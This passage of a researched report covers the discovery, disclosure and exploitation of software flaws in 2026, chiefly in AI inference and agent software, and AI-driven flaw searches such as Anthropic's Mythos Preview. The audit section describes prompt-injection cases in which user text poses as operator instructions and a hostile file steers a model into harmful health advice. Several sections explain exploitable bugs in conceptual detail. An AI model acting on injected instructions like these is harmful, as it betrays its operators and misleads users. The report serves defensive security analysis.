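The difference is weak evidence that flaws in AI software go undiscovered for longer. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible account for 632 of the 890 flaws. TensorFlow is a machine-learning library, but Django is a framework for building websites and Ansible a tool for configuring servers. The waiting times therefore mostly describe a few large, established projects.

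Known flaws were just as unevenly spread over time. In 2021, the peak year, 200 of the 239 disclosed flaws were in TensorFlow. Packages that appeared at least seven times across the 52 projects had an average of about 32 known flaws each, compared with 12 for those that appeared only once. Widely used packages may contain more code or attract more reviewers. Across all packages, however, the link between use and known flaws was too weak to rule out chance. About 60% of the packages appeared only once, and a short list of known flaws in one of those is weak evidence of its quality.

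Projects also kept using dependency versions with known flaws. Of the 33 projects that specified which versions to install, 25 allowed at least one vulnerable version. A buyer who searches vulnerability databases only for the project's own name would miss these flaws.

The median of 56.2 months allows a rough estimate of how many flaws may still be hidden in a young library. A library first released in January 2025 was 23 months old in December 2026. If its original flaws surfaced at a constant rate with that median, only about a quarter of them would be public by then. The true share could be higher, because many of the flaws in the study surfaced within a few months and searching has since become faster. It could also be lower, because the study leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet.

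### The jump in 2026

By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 disclosures for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). CVE.ICU, another tracker, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

The clearest sign that the search itself changed comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reports that with the help of language models the team now finds several flaws a week in targets where it once found a few a year. If "several" and "a few" stand for similar numbers, that is roughly a fifty-fold increase. Developers will have added code to those targets in the meantime, but surely not fifty times as much, so most of the flaws were presumably already there when Project Zero, one of the world's most skilled teams,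 was finding only a few a year.

Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 5,045 vulnerability disclosures in total in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). The flaws it judged were likely found by AI were more serious than the rest. Half allowed remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run programs on the target from elsewhere, compared with 26% of other flaws. Only 39% were low-risk, compared with 69% of the others.

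The group attributes much of this difference to researchers' tendency to point AI agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning broadly. The extra search effort is therefore uneven, and a new agent framework may have received a lot of it or none.

AI software as a category has received some attention. A Google group tracked more than 1,500 AI-related flaws disclosed in 2026, including 782 in frameworks that coordinate agents and 212 in inference servers and similar infrastructure. Nearly a quarter of the 212 involved interfaces without authentication or requests that make a server fetch an address chosen by the attacker. vLLM's maintainers warn about both problems. Shifat and colleagues had found only 295 advisories in about 13 months, but they searched a single database by keyword, and Google's category may be broader.

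### Other explanations for the jump

Part of the rise would probably have happened anyway, as people wrote new software and more organisations reported flaws. CVE submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. At that pace, disclosures would have risen from 48,150 in 2025 to about 62,000 in 2026. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, had forecast 66,000 for 2026, but disclosures passed that total in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Ordinary growth therefore accounts for less than a third of the increase.

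The timing also suggests that the increase came from greater search effort, since the world's stock of software cannot have doubled between spring and autumn. *Google* (Greig, 2026) cites figures from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) showing that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were one-third higher than a year earlier. That is close to the ordinary rate of increase, so the big increase came later. In April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with strong hacking skills. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that AI systems have since been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them.

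Changes in how flaws are reported can also raise the total, even if the software has not changed. Three security companies began assigning CVEs to flaws in WordPress plugins on a large scale, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) links the rise in exploited flaws from 2024 onwards to that change. The plugins' flaws may simply have become better documented. The companies' change came too early to explain most of the 2026 jump, but VulnCheck has also recently started assigning more CVEs, and other organisations may have done the same.

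Suppliers also affect the monthly figures. Disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, although they still made up only 3% of the total. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google's analysts attribute this increase to a wider range of affected suppliers and to suppliers publishing many flaws at once. Greig names Oracle and the router company Totolink among a handful of suppliers behind many of the year's disclosures. The figures also include an unknown number of invented flaws, like the 54 that JFrog found in the catalogue.

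Nobody can say exactly how much of the rise is due to AI. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of it to AI, KIberblick reports. But in the two lists that VulnCheck combined for its half-year report, only 1,061 flaws, about 3% of the disclosures in that period, are credited to AI. Google's analysts say that public data undercount AI discoveries. Bressers's estimate is therefore a judgement, but it fits the timing and Project Zero's experience.

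A fall in disclosures would be just as hard to interpret. According to a news report that Hendrix and Faler list, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs in November that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Searchers may have found most of what current tools can find in Linux, which would resemble the decline in OpenBSD, or they may have moved on to other software.

### How many disclosed flaws attackers use

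Most disclosed flaws never lead to a known attack. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws, equal to 1.4% of the flaws disclosed in those months. The ratio was 2.7% in the second half of 2023. It fell because disclosures grew faster than newly exploited flaws, by 45% compared with 10% over the previous six months.

Attackers may still exploit many of the flaws disclosed in 2026, since 148 of the 495 exploited flaws had been public for more than a year. The 1.4% therefore does not measure the share of 2026's flaws that attackers will ever exploit.

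The share of disclosed flaws that are exploited also depends on who is counting. For 2025, Google's analysts counted 127 exploited flaws, while VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884, or 0.3% and 1.8% of that year's 48,150 disclosures. CISA's official catalogue of exploited flaws gained 324 entries in 2026 up to 27 November, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), which is also about 0.3% of disclosures.

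Records of attacks, like records of flaws, depend on uneven attention, because they include only the attacks that someone notices. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers, but it saw only 61 of the 495 exploited flaws being used against them. It relied on others for the rest, and 79 different sources were the first to report at least one case. Patchstack, which monitors WordPress plugins, was first most often, and content management systems such as WordPress accounted for a third of the exploited flaws.

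Evidence on whether attackers have become faster is mixed. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

Google's analysts see a clearer acceleration. Mascellino reports that they counted 18 newly exploited flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose less, from eight a month to 11, although there were 22 in August. Most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, and the analysts suspect that attackers use AI to work out an exploit from a patch. After an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more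 groups followed within the week. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an exploit. Operators may therefore have only days to react to a newly disclosed flaw, even though most flaws are never exploited.

So far, attackers have exploited flaws discovered by AI at about the same rate as flaws in general. Of the 1,061 such flaws on VulnCheck's combined list, 14 (1.3%) have confirmed exploitation.

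The figures for AI products are less settled. VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in these products in the first half of 2026. Google's analysts wrote in September that only a handful of the 1,500 AI-related flaws in their data were confirmed to have been exploited, and that they had not yet seen attackers use a zero-day against AI infrastructure. The two organisations may define the category differently, since VulnCheck's list includes general workflow tools such as n8n. By either count, the exploited share is probably around 2% or less.

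Because these shares are so low, the absence of a known breach is very weak evidence that software is sound. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 90% chance that a server has a flaw, and treat 1.4% as the chance that anyone would have seen an attacker use that flaw. If the supplier can say only that nobody is known to have broken into the server, Bayes' rule lowers the buyer's estimate to about 89.9%.

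## Flaws found in widely used AI software

Unlike database totals, individual cases often explain why a particular flaw stayed hidden, because researchers tend to publish how they found it, when it entered the code and what they could do with it.

### ShadowMQ, a flaw that spread by copying

Llama Stack is Meta's open-source toolkit for building applications on language models. In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring running programs, found that it received data through an unauthenticated socket using ZeroMQ, a library for passing data between programs. It then rebuilt the data with pickle, a Python module that can run code embedded in the data it loads, so anyone who could connect to the socket could run code on the machine. Meta released a fix in October 2024 that replaced pickle with JSON.

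The researchers suspected that other projects had the same problem. They found nearly identical code in vLLM, in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and in two more inference servers, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied code between projects, sometimes whole files with few changes. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a comment that its developers had adapted it from vLLM, and Modular used code from both projects in Max Server. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and described it publicly in November 2025.

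The mistake was easy to make because ZeroMQ's Python library has a convenience function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step, and documentation rarely warns about the danger. Developers who copied a fast design from another project copied the function too. The design's use by several well-funded teams was therefore not independent evidence that it was safe, since the copies all reflected one team's decision.

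An attacker who reached one of these sockets could have read customers' prompts, stolen models or moved on to other machines. Oligo demonstrated working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but did not report any real-world attacks. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Many of these sockets may not be vulnerable, because many programs use ZeroMQ without pickle.

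Nvidia responded by adding a check that each message comes from someone who holds a shared secret, and Modular replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact data format. Oligo lists the socket flaw in vLLM's old engine as fixed, although the maintainers had replaced that engine rather than repaired it. In their notice in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), the maintainers add that the flaw mattered only when the engine split a model across several machines, which they did not expect to be common. When Oligo published its account, Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

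The pattern continued after it became public. In 2026 Orca Security, another security company, reported two more unauthenticated sockets in SGLang that unpickled whatever they received. The maintainers had not responded by the time Orca published. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, noted that each socket was dangerous only if the operator turned on a particular feature. In July INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, listed yet another, in SGLang's backup system, as *CVE-2026-14890* (2026). Each repair had removed one instance and left others elsewhere in the same project.

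Two more inference servers had the same combination. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes a server that checked each message's type only after unpickling it, by which time a hostile message would already have run its code. The other server, KTransformers, appears in the catalogue twice. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026), from April, covers versions up to 0.5.3, and OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026), from July, covers versions up to 0.6.3. Both seem to describe the same socket. If so, someone who relied on the April entry would have wrongly concluded that version 0.6.3 was safe.

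### LMCache and its nearly empty record

LMCache is open-source software that speeds up servers such as vLLM by storing computed results for reuse. In one mode, it runs as a separate server, which vLLM's workers reach through a ZeroMQ socket. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), Yuval Moravchick of JFrog found that this socket, too, lacked authentication and that the server unpickled one type of message. As in LMDeploy, the server checked the message's type too late. JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October 2026 and rated its severity 9.8 out of 10.

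The flaw in LMCache had been present for a year, since version 0.3.9 was released in October 2025. Meta had fixed the same mistake in Llama Stack a year before that release, and Oligo publicly described the pattern a month after it. The information needed to find the flaw was therefore available for almost the whole year.

In July 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Lmcache package* (2026) listed one flaw in LMCache, a weak hash function that an attacker could exploit only locally and with difficulty. A buyer who checked the list would have found little cause for concern. The entry showed that someone had examined part of LMCache, but that part did not include the socket.

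By default, LMCache's socket accepted connections only from the machine it ran on. But operators who share a cache between machines have to change that setting, and the project's example configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, set it to accept connections on every network interface. The official containers also ran LMCache as root, the account with full control, so an attacker who reached the socket could have run any command inside the container as root.

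Nobody can say with confidence whether attackers used the flaw, because JFrog's advisory gave operators no way to tell. The maintainers had no fix at first, but by 16 October they had released version 0.5.6. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), this version replaces pickle with a format that allows only listed data types. The maintainers also changed the example configuration to accept only local connections and stopped running the containers as root.

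Other reports arrived at almost the same time. On 6 October a GitHub user filed six, alleging among other things that outsiders could read cached data belonging to different customers. The maintainers had not confirmed these when The Hacker News wrote about them. The aggregator vuln.today lists a second critical flaw from 7 October, in a web path that runs scripts sent to it without requiring a login. This burst of reports after a quiet year resembles the honeymoon effect that Clark and colleagues described, although one case cannot show whether the first discovery prompted the others.

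LMCache also introduced a problem into vLLM, which uses a secret value called a cache salt to stop customers from timing one another's prompts. Until vLLM's developers fixed the flaw in September 2026, a single request with a malformed cache salt could crash the engine. The flaw affected only servers connected to LMCache in this mode, so someone who tested vLLM by itself would have missed it.

### Memory errors in llama.cpp

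llama.cpp is a program for running models on one's own hardware, and it is the engine inside Ollama, LM Studio and hundreds of smaller products. Its developers wrote it in C and C++, languages in which programmers manage memory by hand. If one part of a program releases a block of memory while another part is still using it, an attacker may be able to fill the block with chosen data. Programmers call this error a use-after-free.

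*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026), which accompanied a talk at the hacking conference DEF CON 34 in August, describes ten flaws in llama.cpp. Tokarev and Itach work for the security company Cyera, which had already found a serious flaw in Ollama. They focused on three places where outside data or commands reach manually managed memory: the link to Android apps, the web server and the header of model files. To find use-after-free errors, they traced normal operation as a single sequence of steps. They then imagined two sequences running at once and looked for moments when one could release something the other still needed, a situation that never arises in tests that send one request at a time.

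One of these flaws came from a feature that saves memory. llama-server, the program's web server, can go to sleep after a period without requests, which unloads its model. A worker that receives a request first checks that the server is awake and then reads the request, which takes a while if the request is long. If the server goes to sleep before the worker finishes reading, the worker tries to use a vocabulary that is no longer in memory. The developers introduced the flaw on 21 December 2025, and Cyera reported it about four months later. It affects only servers whose operators have turned on the sleep feature.

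Descriptions of this flaw go beyond what the researchers demonstrated. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* says that attackers can use it to run any code, though only if their requests arrive within a narrow window of time. In roughly one attempt in 100, Tokarev and Itach gained control over an address from which the server read, but they did not run code. To do so, they would also have had to defeat another protection and build a convincing fake object in memory. Red Hat's description is therefore a plausible worst case that nobody had demonstrated on llama-server.

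Researchers exploited a flaw in llama.cpp's sample Android integration to run their own code. Developers of dozens of other projects had copied the sample. llama.cpp's maintainers replaced it in December 2025, but those developers had to replace the code in their own projects themselves.

Cyera's researchers reported their first finding, a memory overflow, to the maintainers in July 2025, but the public CVE catalogue still had no entry for it some ten months later. The maintainers closed the report in January 2026 without a fix. The researchers had also approached MITRE, which runs the CVE Program, in October 2025, but it issued request numbers and no CVEs. They eventually turned to VulnCheck, which reserved ten CVEs in May 2026. On 1 June five of the ten flaws still had no official patch, so Cyera published its own. This is the researchers' account, and the maintainers had some grounds for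 closing the Android reports, since they had just replaced the code in question.

### A component that people had already examined

llama.cpp also includes an optional RPC server, which lets several machines share the work of running one model. It has no authentication. In November 2026 VulnCheck disclosed a critical flaw in it, found by Min P. Hong of the company SEWORKS. As Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains, the server normally checks that copied data will land in the right part of memory. It skipped this check if the destination had no elements. An attacker could therefore write data elsewhere in memory and crash the server or take it over.

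The flaw was probably about two months old. The first affected build is 11450. Build 9445 was current on 1 June and build 12604 came out on 21 November, so if builds were released at a steady pace, build 11450 would have appeared in mid-September. The developers released a fix on 24 November, two days before the disclosure. Faisal knew of no attacks, and ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists no public exploit.

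People had been examining this server for more than a year. Rohlf (2025) had done so by July 2025, in *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server*. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes a flaw, made public in April 2026, that made the server skip its memory checks whenever a certain field was zero. VulnCheck has also published a use-after-free flaw in the same server. According to Faisal, the November flaw was the component's third critical flaw in about five weeks.

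No earlier reviewer could have found a flaw that the developers had not yet written. The similarity between the April and November flaws is more worrying, because in both cases an empty or zero value let a request skip a safety check. Searching new code for similar shortcuts after the April flaw might have caught the November one. Past reviews are better evidence of security if the developers also changed how they write or check such code.

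### Attacks on LiteLLM and Langflow

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to model providers. It often holds the company's keys for all of them, which makes it a valuable target. Microsoft (2026) describes a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway in which attackers collected these keys and the password to the gateway's database. They then copied records of models and customer keys from the database, prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and installed a login key so they could return. They also removed other miners' scheduled tasks, presumably because they expected to find rivals on the machine.

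Microsoft's investigators are highly confident that the attackers got in through the exposed gateway, and the evidence fits a combination of two published flaws. The first, in LiteLLM itself, let a logged-in user run commands through a feature for testing connections to tools. The second, in Starlette, a web library that LiteLLM uses, could let an outsider get past the login. An assessor who looked only at the LiteLLM flaw might have given it a low priority because it required a login, but the Starlette flaw may have removed that requirement.

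The same investigators studied a break-in at RAGFlow, a system that supplies models with relevant documents. The attackers altered it to copy any provider key that a customer added. Several published flaws could explain how they got in, but the investigators could not establish which, if any, the attackers used. Catalogues of exploited flaws cannot list an attack like this under a particular flaw, so the low exploitation rates in the previous section partly reflect missing evidence.

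Attackers can also move quickly once a flaw is public. SC Media (2026) reports that they began exploiting a database flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its disclosure. They were even faster with Langflow, a popular framework for building AI agents. *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (SC Media, 2026) reports that a flaw that let outsiders run code without logging in became public on 17 March 2026. The security company Sysdig saw the first attempts to exploit it within 20 hours, and an attacker extracted sensitive data just under 25 hours after disclosure.

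These Langflow attacks hit honeypots, decoy systems that Sysdig runs to observe attackers. They show that attackers were trying the flaw against machines they came across on the internet, but not how many real companies were harmed. The honeypots reveal less about the period before disclosure, because an attacker with a secret exploit has good reason to save it for chosen victims.

Michael Clark of Sysdig says that attackers took 23 days on average to exploit a flaw in 2025 and now take hours. VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was 80 days. The two figures may measure different sets of flaws, and the attacks that make the news are likely to be the fastest. For a gateway that holds many keys and is open to the internet, it is safer to plan for Clark's estimate of hours.

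LiteLLM still had undiscovered flaws after this attention. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Wiz used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for places where LiteLLM might run a user's input as code. One flaw they found let anyone open a session for using connected tools with a made-up token, and it was exploitable on hundreds of servers on the internet. Another let a logged-in user run code as root.

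Wiz had begun by scanning about 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the internet. Nearly 300 accepted a default master key or required no key at all. Anyone could have used these servers without finding a flaw in the code. An assessor can discover this problem only by checking the particular server.

### When maintainers dispute a flaw

llama.cpp's own documentation calls the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and tells operators never to run it on an open network. Someone who exposes it anyway has ignored a clear warning. Its maintainers nevertheless fixed the November flaw, but developers sometimes deny that such a problem is a vulnerability at all.

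The best-known dispute concerns Ray, software from the company Anyscale that spreads Python programs across many machines. Ray runs the programs that users submit, and in the versions at issue, anyone who could reach the submission interface could submit one without a password. The CVE catalogue lists the problem as CVE-2023-48022, with a note that Anyscale disputes it. Anyscale argued that running submitted code is Ray's purpose and that it had told operators in the documentation to keep Ray inside a strictly controlled network.

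In March 2024, Oligo's researchers reported that attackers had been targeting exposed Ray servers since September 2023. The researchers named the campaign ShadowRay. The attackers stole credentials and used the victims' GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

Anyscale's position has some merit. Many useful programs are safe only on a private network, and a catalogue that listed them all would be hard to use. The operator also controls the firewall, which the developer cannot inspect. But the argument is weaker when a project makes the unsafe arrangement easy, as LMCache did with its example configuration. It also depends on everyone on the private network being trustworthy. Faisal points out that internal networks are often wider than operators realise, so an intruder who takes over one machine may be able to reach an unprotected port on another. An assessor does not have to decide who is right, because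 the danger depends on who can reach the port, whatever the catalogue calls the problem.

The dispute matters more to companies that rely on automated scanners. The most common kind lists the packages in a system and compares their names and versions with a database of known flaws. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* says that such tools fail to identify flaws like the one in Llama Stack. Oligo sells a competing approach, but the ShadowMQ cases support its claim. A scanner whose database lists a flaw in vLLM will not detect the same code inside SGLang, because it searches by package name. It will also miss a flaw that has no CVE and, depending on its settings, may leave out disputed entries. Tools that compare the code itself can find close copies.

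### Why these cases do not give a rate

LMCache had a critical flaw while its public record was empty, but one case does not show how often software with a clean record has a serious flaw.

Published cases can't be used to calculate how often researchers find a serious flaw in the programs they search, because they mostly write about searches that succeed. Cyera presented ten flaws at DEF CON, but someone who spends a month on a library and finds nothing is unlikely to give a talk about it. Suppose researchers have published serious flaws in five programs. They would have found flaws in 83% of the programs they searched if they searched six, but in only 1% if they searched 500, and the five published accounts would be the same in both cases.

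Researchers often prefer to examine popular programs, where a discovery matters more, or programs that resemble ones in which they have already found flaws. An obscure library might be less secure than these because nobody has reviewed it, or more secure because it is small and never opens a network port. To estimate how common flaws are in AI software, someone would need a list of every program that researchers searched, including those in which they found nothing, and a record of how hard they looked.

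## Code audits and large automated searches

Published cases are biased towards successful searches. An audit that spends the same time on every project in a list avoids part of this bias. In late 2024 Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work, paid for such an audit. With support from the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), the security company Ada Logics examined 25 popular AI projects, including llama.cpp, Ollama, Ray and LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models.

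### Four hours per project

Korczynski and Korczynski of Ada Logics report that auditors manually reviewed each project for four hours, focusing on flaws specific to language models. The auditors found ten such vulnerabilities in about 100 hours. One application joined user and operator messages into a single string, with markers showing where each began and ended. It did not remove these markers from users' text, so a user could end a message early and write another that the model would treat as the operator's instructions.

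Another application answered questions about files that people uploaded. The auditors showed that a hostile file could make the model give harmful health advice or ignore other files. They could not trace this flaw to any line of code and found it only by thinking about how people would use the application. Two more flaws involved data that applications downloaded and used without checking. The auditors did not see any of the 25 projects use a signature, checksum or record of origin to verify such data.

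The auditors also examined the developers' precautions. Nineteen projects ran no security static analysis, which scans source code for dangerous patterns without executing it. Sixteen had no security policy telling outsiders how to report a flaw. No project's developers had consistently reviewed all code changes. Twenty projects had dependencies with known vulnerabilities, though in a few cases most of these were in example code.

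Two projects had fuzz tests, but neither ran them continuously. The auditors wrote fuzz tests for a third and connected it to OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Those tests later found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security. Fuzzing this one project found at least as many security-relevant bugs as the manual review found AI-specific flaws across all 25 projects. The two methods find different things, however, because a fuzzer detects crashes and would not detect a model following a stranger's instructions.

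Of the 25 projects, 13 had CVEs from the previous two years. The auditors looked for signs of earlier security work on the other 12 and found none. A buyer who ranked the projects by number of known flaws, fewest first, would have put these 12 at the top, apparently because nobody had examined them.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A CVE is a sign that someone has searched for flaws, so the 13 projects were bound to show some security work. A project that had withstood a private review would look the same as one that nobody had examined. Projects with CVEs may also be larger or more exposed. The best test of whether a clean record indicates security would have been to compare the number of new flaws in the 12 projects with clean records and in the other 13. Readers can't make that comparison because the auditors, to protect confidentiality, did not link the ten new flaws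 to specific projects in the published report.

If each of the ten AI-specific flaws belongs to only one project, the four-hour reviews found none in at least 15 projects. The auditors say that such a short review leaves much to discover. Cyera's researchers later reported ten flaws in llama.cpp, one of the audited projects, although at least one of those flaws was introduced after the audit.

### A search with one agent per file

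In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic put far more search effort into software that people had been testing for decades. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe placing a program and its source code in a container with no internet access. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet may get a 5.

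The researchers then start many agents, which are copies of the model that can run commands, and essentially ask each to find a security vulnerability in a different file, starting with the highest-ranked files. Each agent reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and runs the program to test the guess. It either reports that it found nothing or describes a flaw and how to reproduce it. Another agent reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important. People check the most serious flaws before Anthropic reports them to the maintainers.

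Assigning hundreds of agents different files keeps them from reporting the same flaw. It also leads the model to files that a human reviewer might skip, assuming someone has already checked them. However, if the model wrongly gives a file a 1 in the ranking, the budget may run out before any agent reads it.

The team concentrated on memory errors, partly because they are easy to confirm. AddressSanitizer detects when a program accesses memory it should not, so false reports are easy to reject. No such tool exists for logic errors, such as a login page that admits the wrong person. The best-verified results therefore apply more directly to software like llama.cpp, which is written in C and C++, than to Python frameworks, where unsafe deserialization and missing login checks are more typical.

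### Why decades of testing missed two flaws

One search found a way to crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol that numbers the bytes sent over a connection and resends any that get lost. A receiver can acknowledge separate ranges of bytes, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps between them. OpenBSD has supported this since 1998. When an acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD shrinks or deletes the gaps that the acknowledged range fills and adds any new gap to the end of the list. The code checked that the end of the acknowledged range was valid but didn't check the start.

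The missing check is harmless unless a single acknowledgement deletes the only hole in the list and also adds a new one. The system then tries to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer exists, and crashes. For both to happen, the range has to start at or before the hole and also after the highest byte acknowledged so far. That seems impossible, because the hole comes before that byte.

But TCP's byte numbers return to zero after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock, and OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by going the shorter way round. Suppose the hole starts at 12 on a clock face and the highest acknowledged byte is at 1. By the shorter way, a range that starts halfway between 6 and 7 is five and a half hours before 12 and five and a half hours after 1, so it meets both conditions.

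To see the flaw, a reviewer would have to consider the comparison, the list and the missing check together. The comparison is correct for every number that a real connection produces, and a reviewer who checked the list would probably have dismissed the dangerous case as impossible. A fuzzer is also unlikely to trigger the flaw by chance, because it would need a live connection with exactly one hole and a starting number from a narrow range on the far side of the circle. The flaw was in OpenBSD, where Ozment and Schechter had found reports of old flaws becoming rarer, so a serious flaw can remain even when reports really do decline.

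The flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, is simpler. In the H.264 video format, each frame consists of small blocks of pixels grouped into slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices from zero and keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. Each entry in the table can hold a number up to 65,535, and FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535 to mean that a position has no slice yet. The slice counter can go higher. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of that slice, writes outside the memory set aside for the data, and crashes.

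Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so ordinary use never triggers the flaw. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Testers often judge a fuzzing campaign by coverage, the share of the code it has run. This line counted as covered, but no test had supplied the value that makes it fail. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical, because an attacker would struggle to do more than crash the program.

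Mythos Preview also found a less subtle flaw, a 17-year-old error in FreeBSD, another Unix-like system. The code could copy up to 400 bytes into a space with room for 96, a mismatch that a careful reader could have spotted at any time. The model then wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of a machine running FreeBSD's network file service.

### What a search costs

The search of OpenBSD took 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the crash cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. A single company that depends on a library could pay for a search of this size.

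The number of runs matters when a search finds nothing. Suppose each run has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw. A search of 100 runs, at about $2,000, would have a 10% chance of finding it. Spending the full $20,000 on 1,000 runs would raise that chance to only 63%. Real runs are less uniform because each agent starts from a chosen file, but a supplier's statement that an AI model scanned the code and found nothing is still hard to interpret without the number of runs.

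### The same code and a stronger searcher

Anthropic regularly tests its models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz. In one comparison, each model ran once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a tester can feed data into the code. The researchers graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each produced about 250 to 275 crashes of grade 1 or 2, one of grade 3, and none higher. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes of grade 1 or 2 and a handful of grade 3 or 4, and it reached grade 5 on ten fully patched targets.

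Opus 4.6 made about 7,000 attempts without a takeover. By the rule of three, its takeover rate should be below about one in 2,300. That limit applies only to attempts by Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, a stronger attacker, achieved a takeover in one in 700 attempts.

The ten takeovers also give a rough estimate of how likely the older model was to detect flaws this serious. If Opus 4.6 had had a 26% chance of taking over each target, it would have failed on all ten only about 5% of the time, so its true chance was probably lower. Even with a 26% chance of detecting such a flaw, a clean result would lower a buyer's estimate that a server has one only from 90% to 87%. The calculation relies on just ten cases, and Opus 4.6 may have noticed some of the flaws without being able to exploit them.

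According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, though part of the increase may come from greater effort the second time.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The OSS-Fuzz comparison cannot settle that dispute because it includes only Anthropic's models. But whichever company has the best model, a clean result depends on the searcher.

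### Counting what Project Glasswing found

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's latest totals as at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and 5,500 more from scans of open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of them are rated high or critical. Anthropic says this is probably an undercount because only some partners answered its survey, and it expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

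Outsiders can check only a small part of this. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may quietly fix flaws in their own products, which then never appear in Anthropic's public list. For the open-source scans, Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
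| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check. "Confirmed" means only that the bug is real. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the rate includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because they fall outside the project's threat model.

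Mythos Preview's severity ratings have been less accurate than its claims that a bug exists. In April, human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real bugs, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

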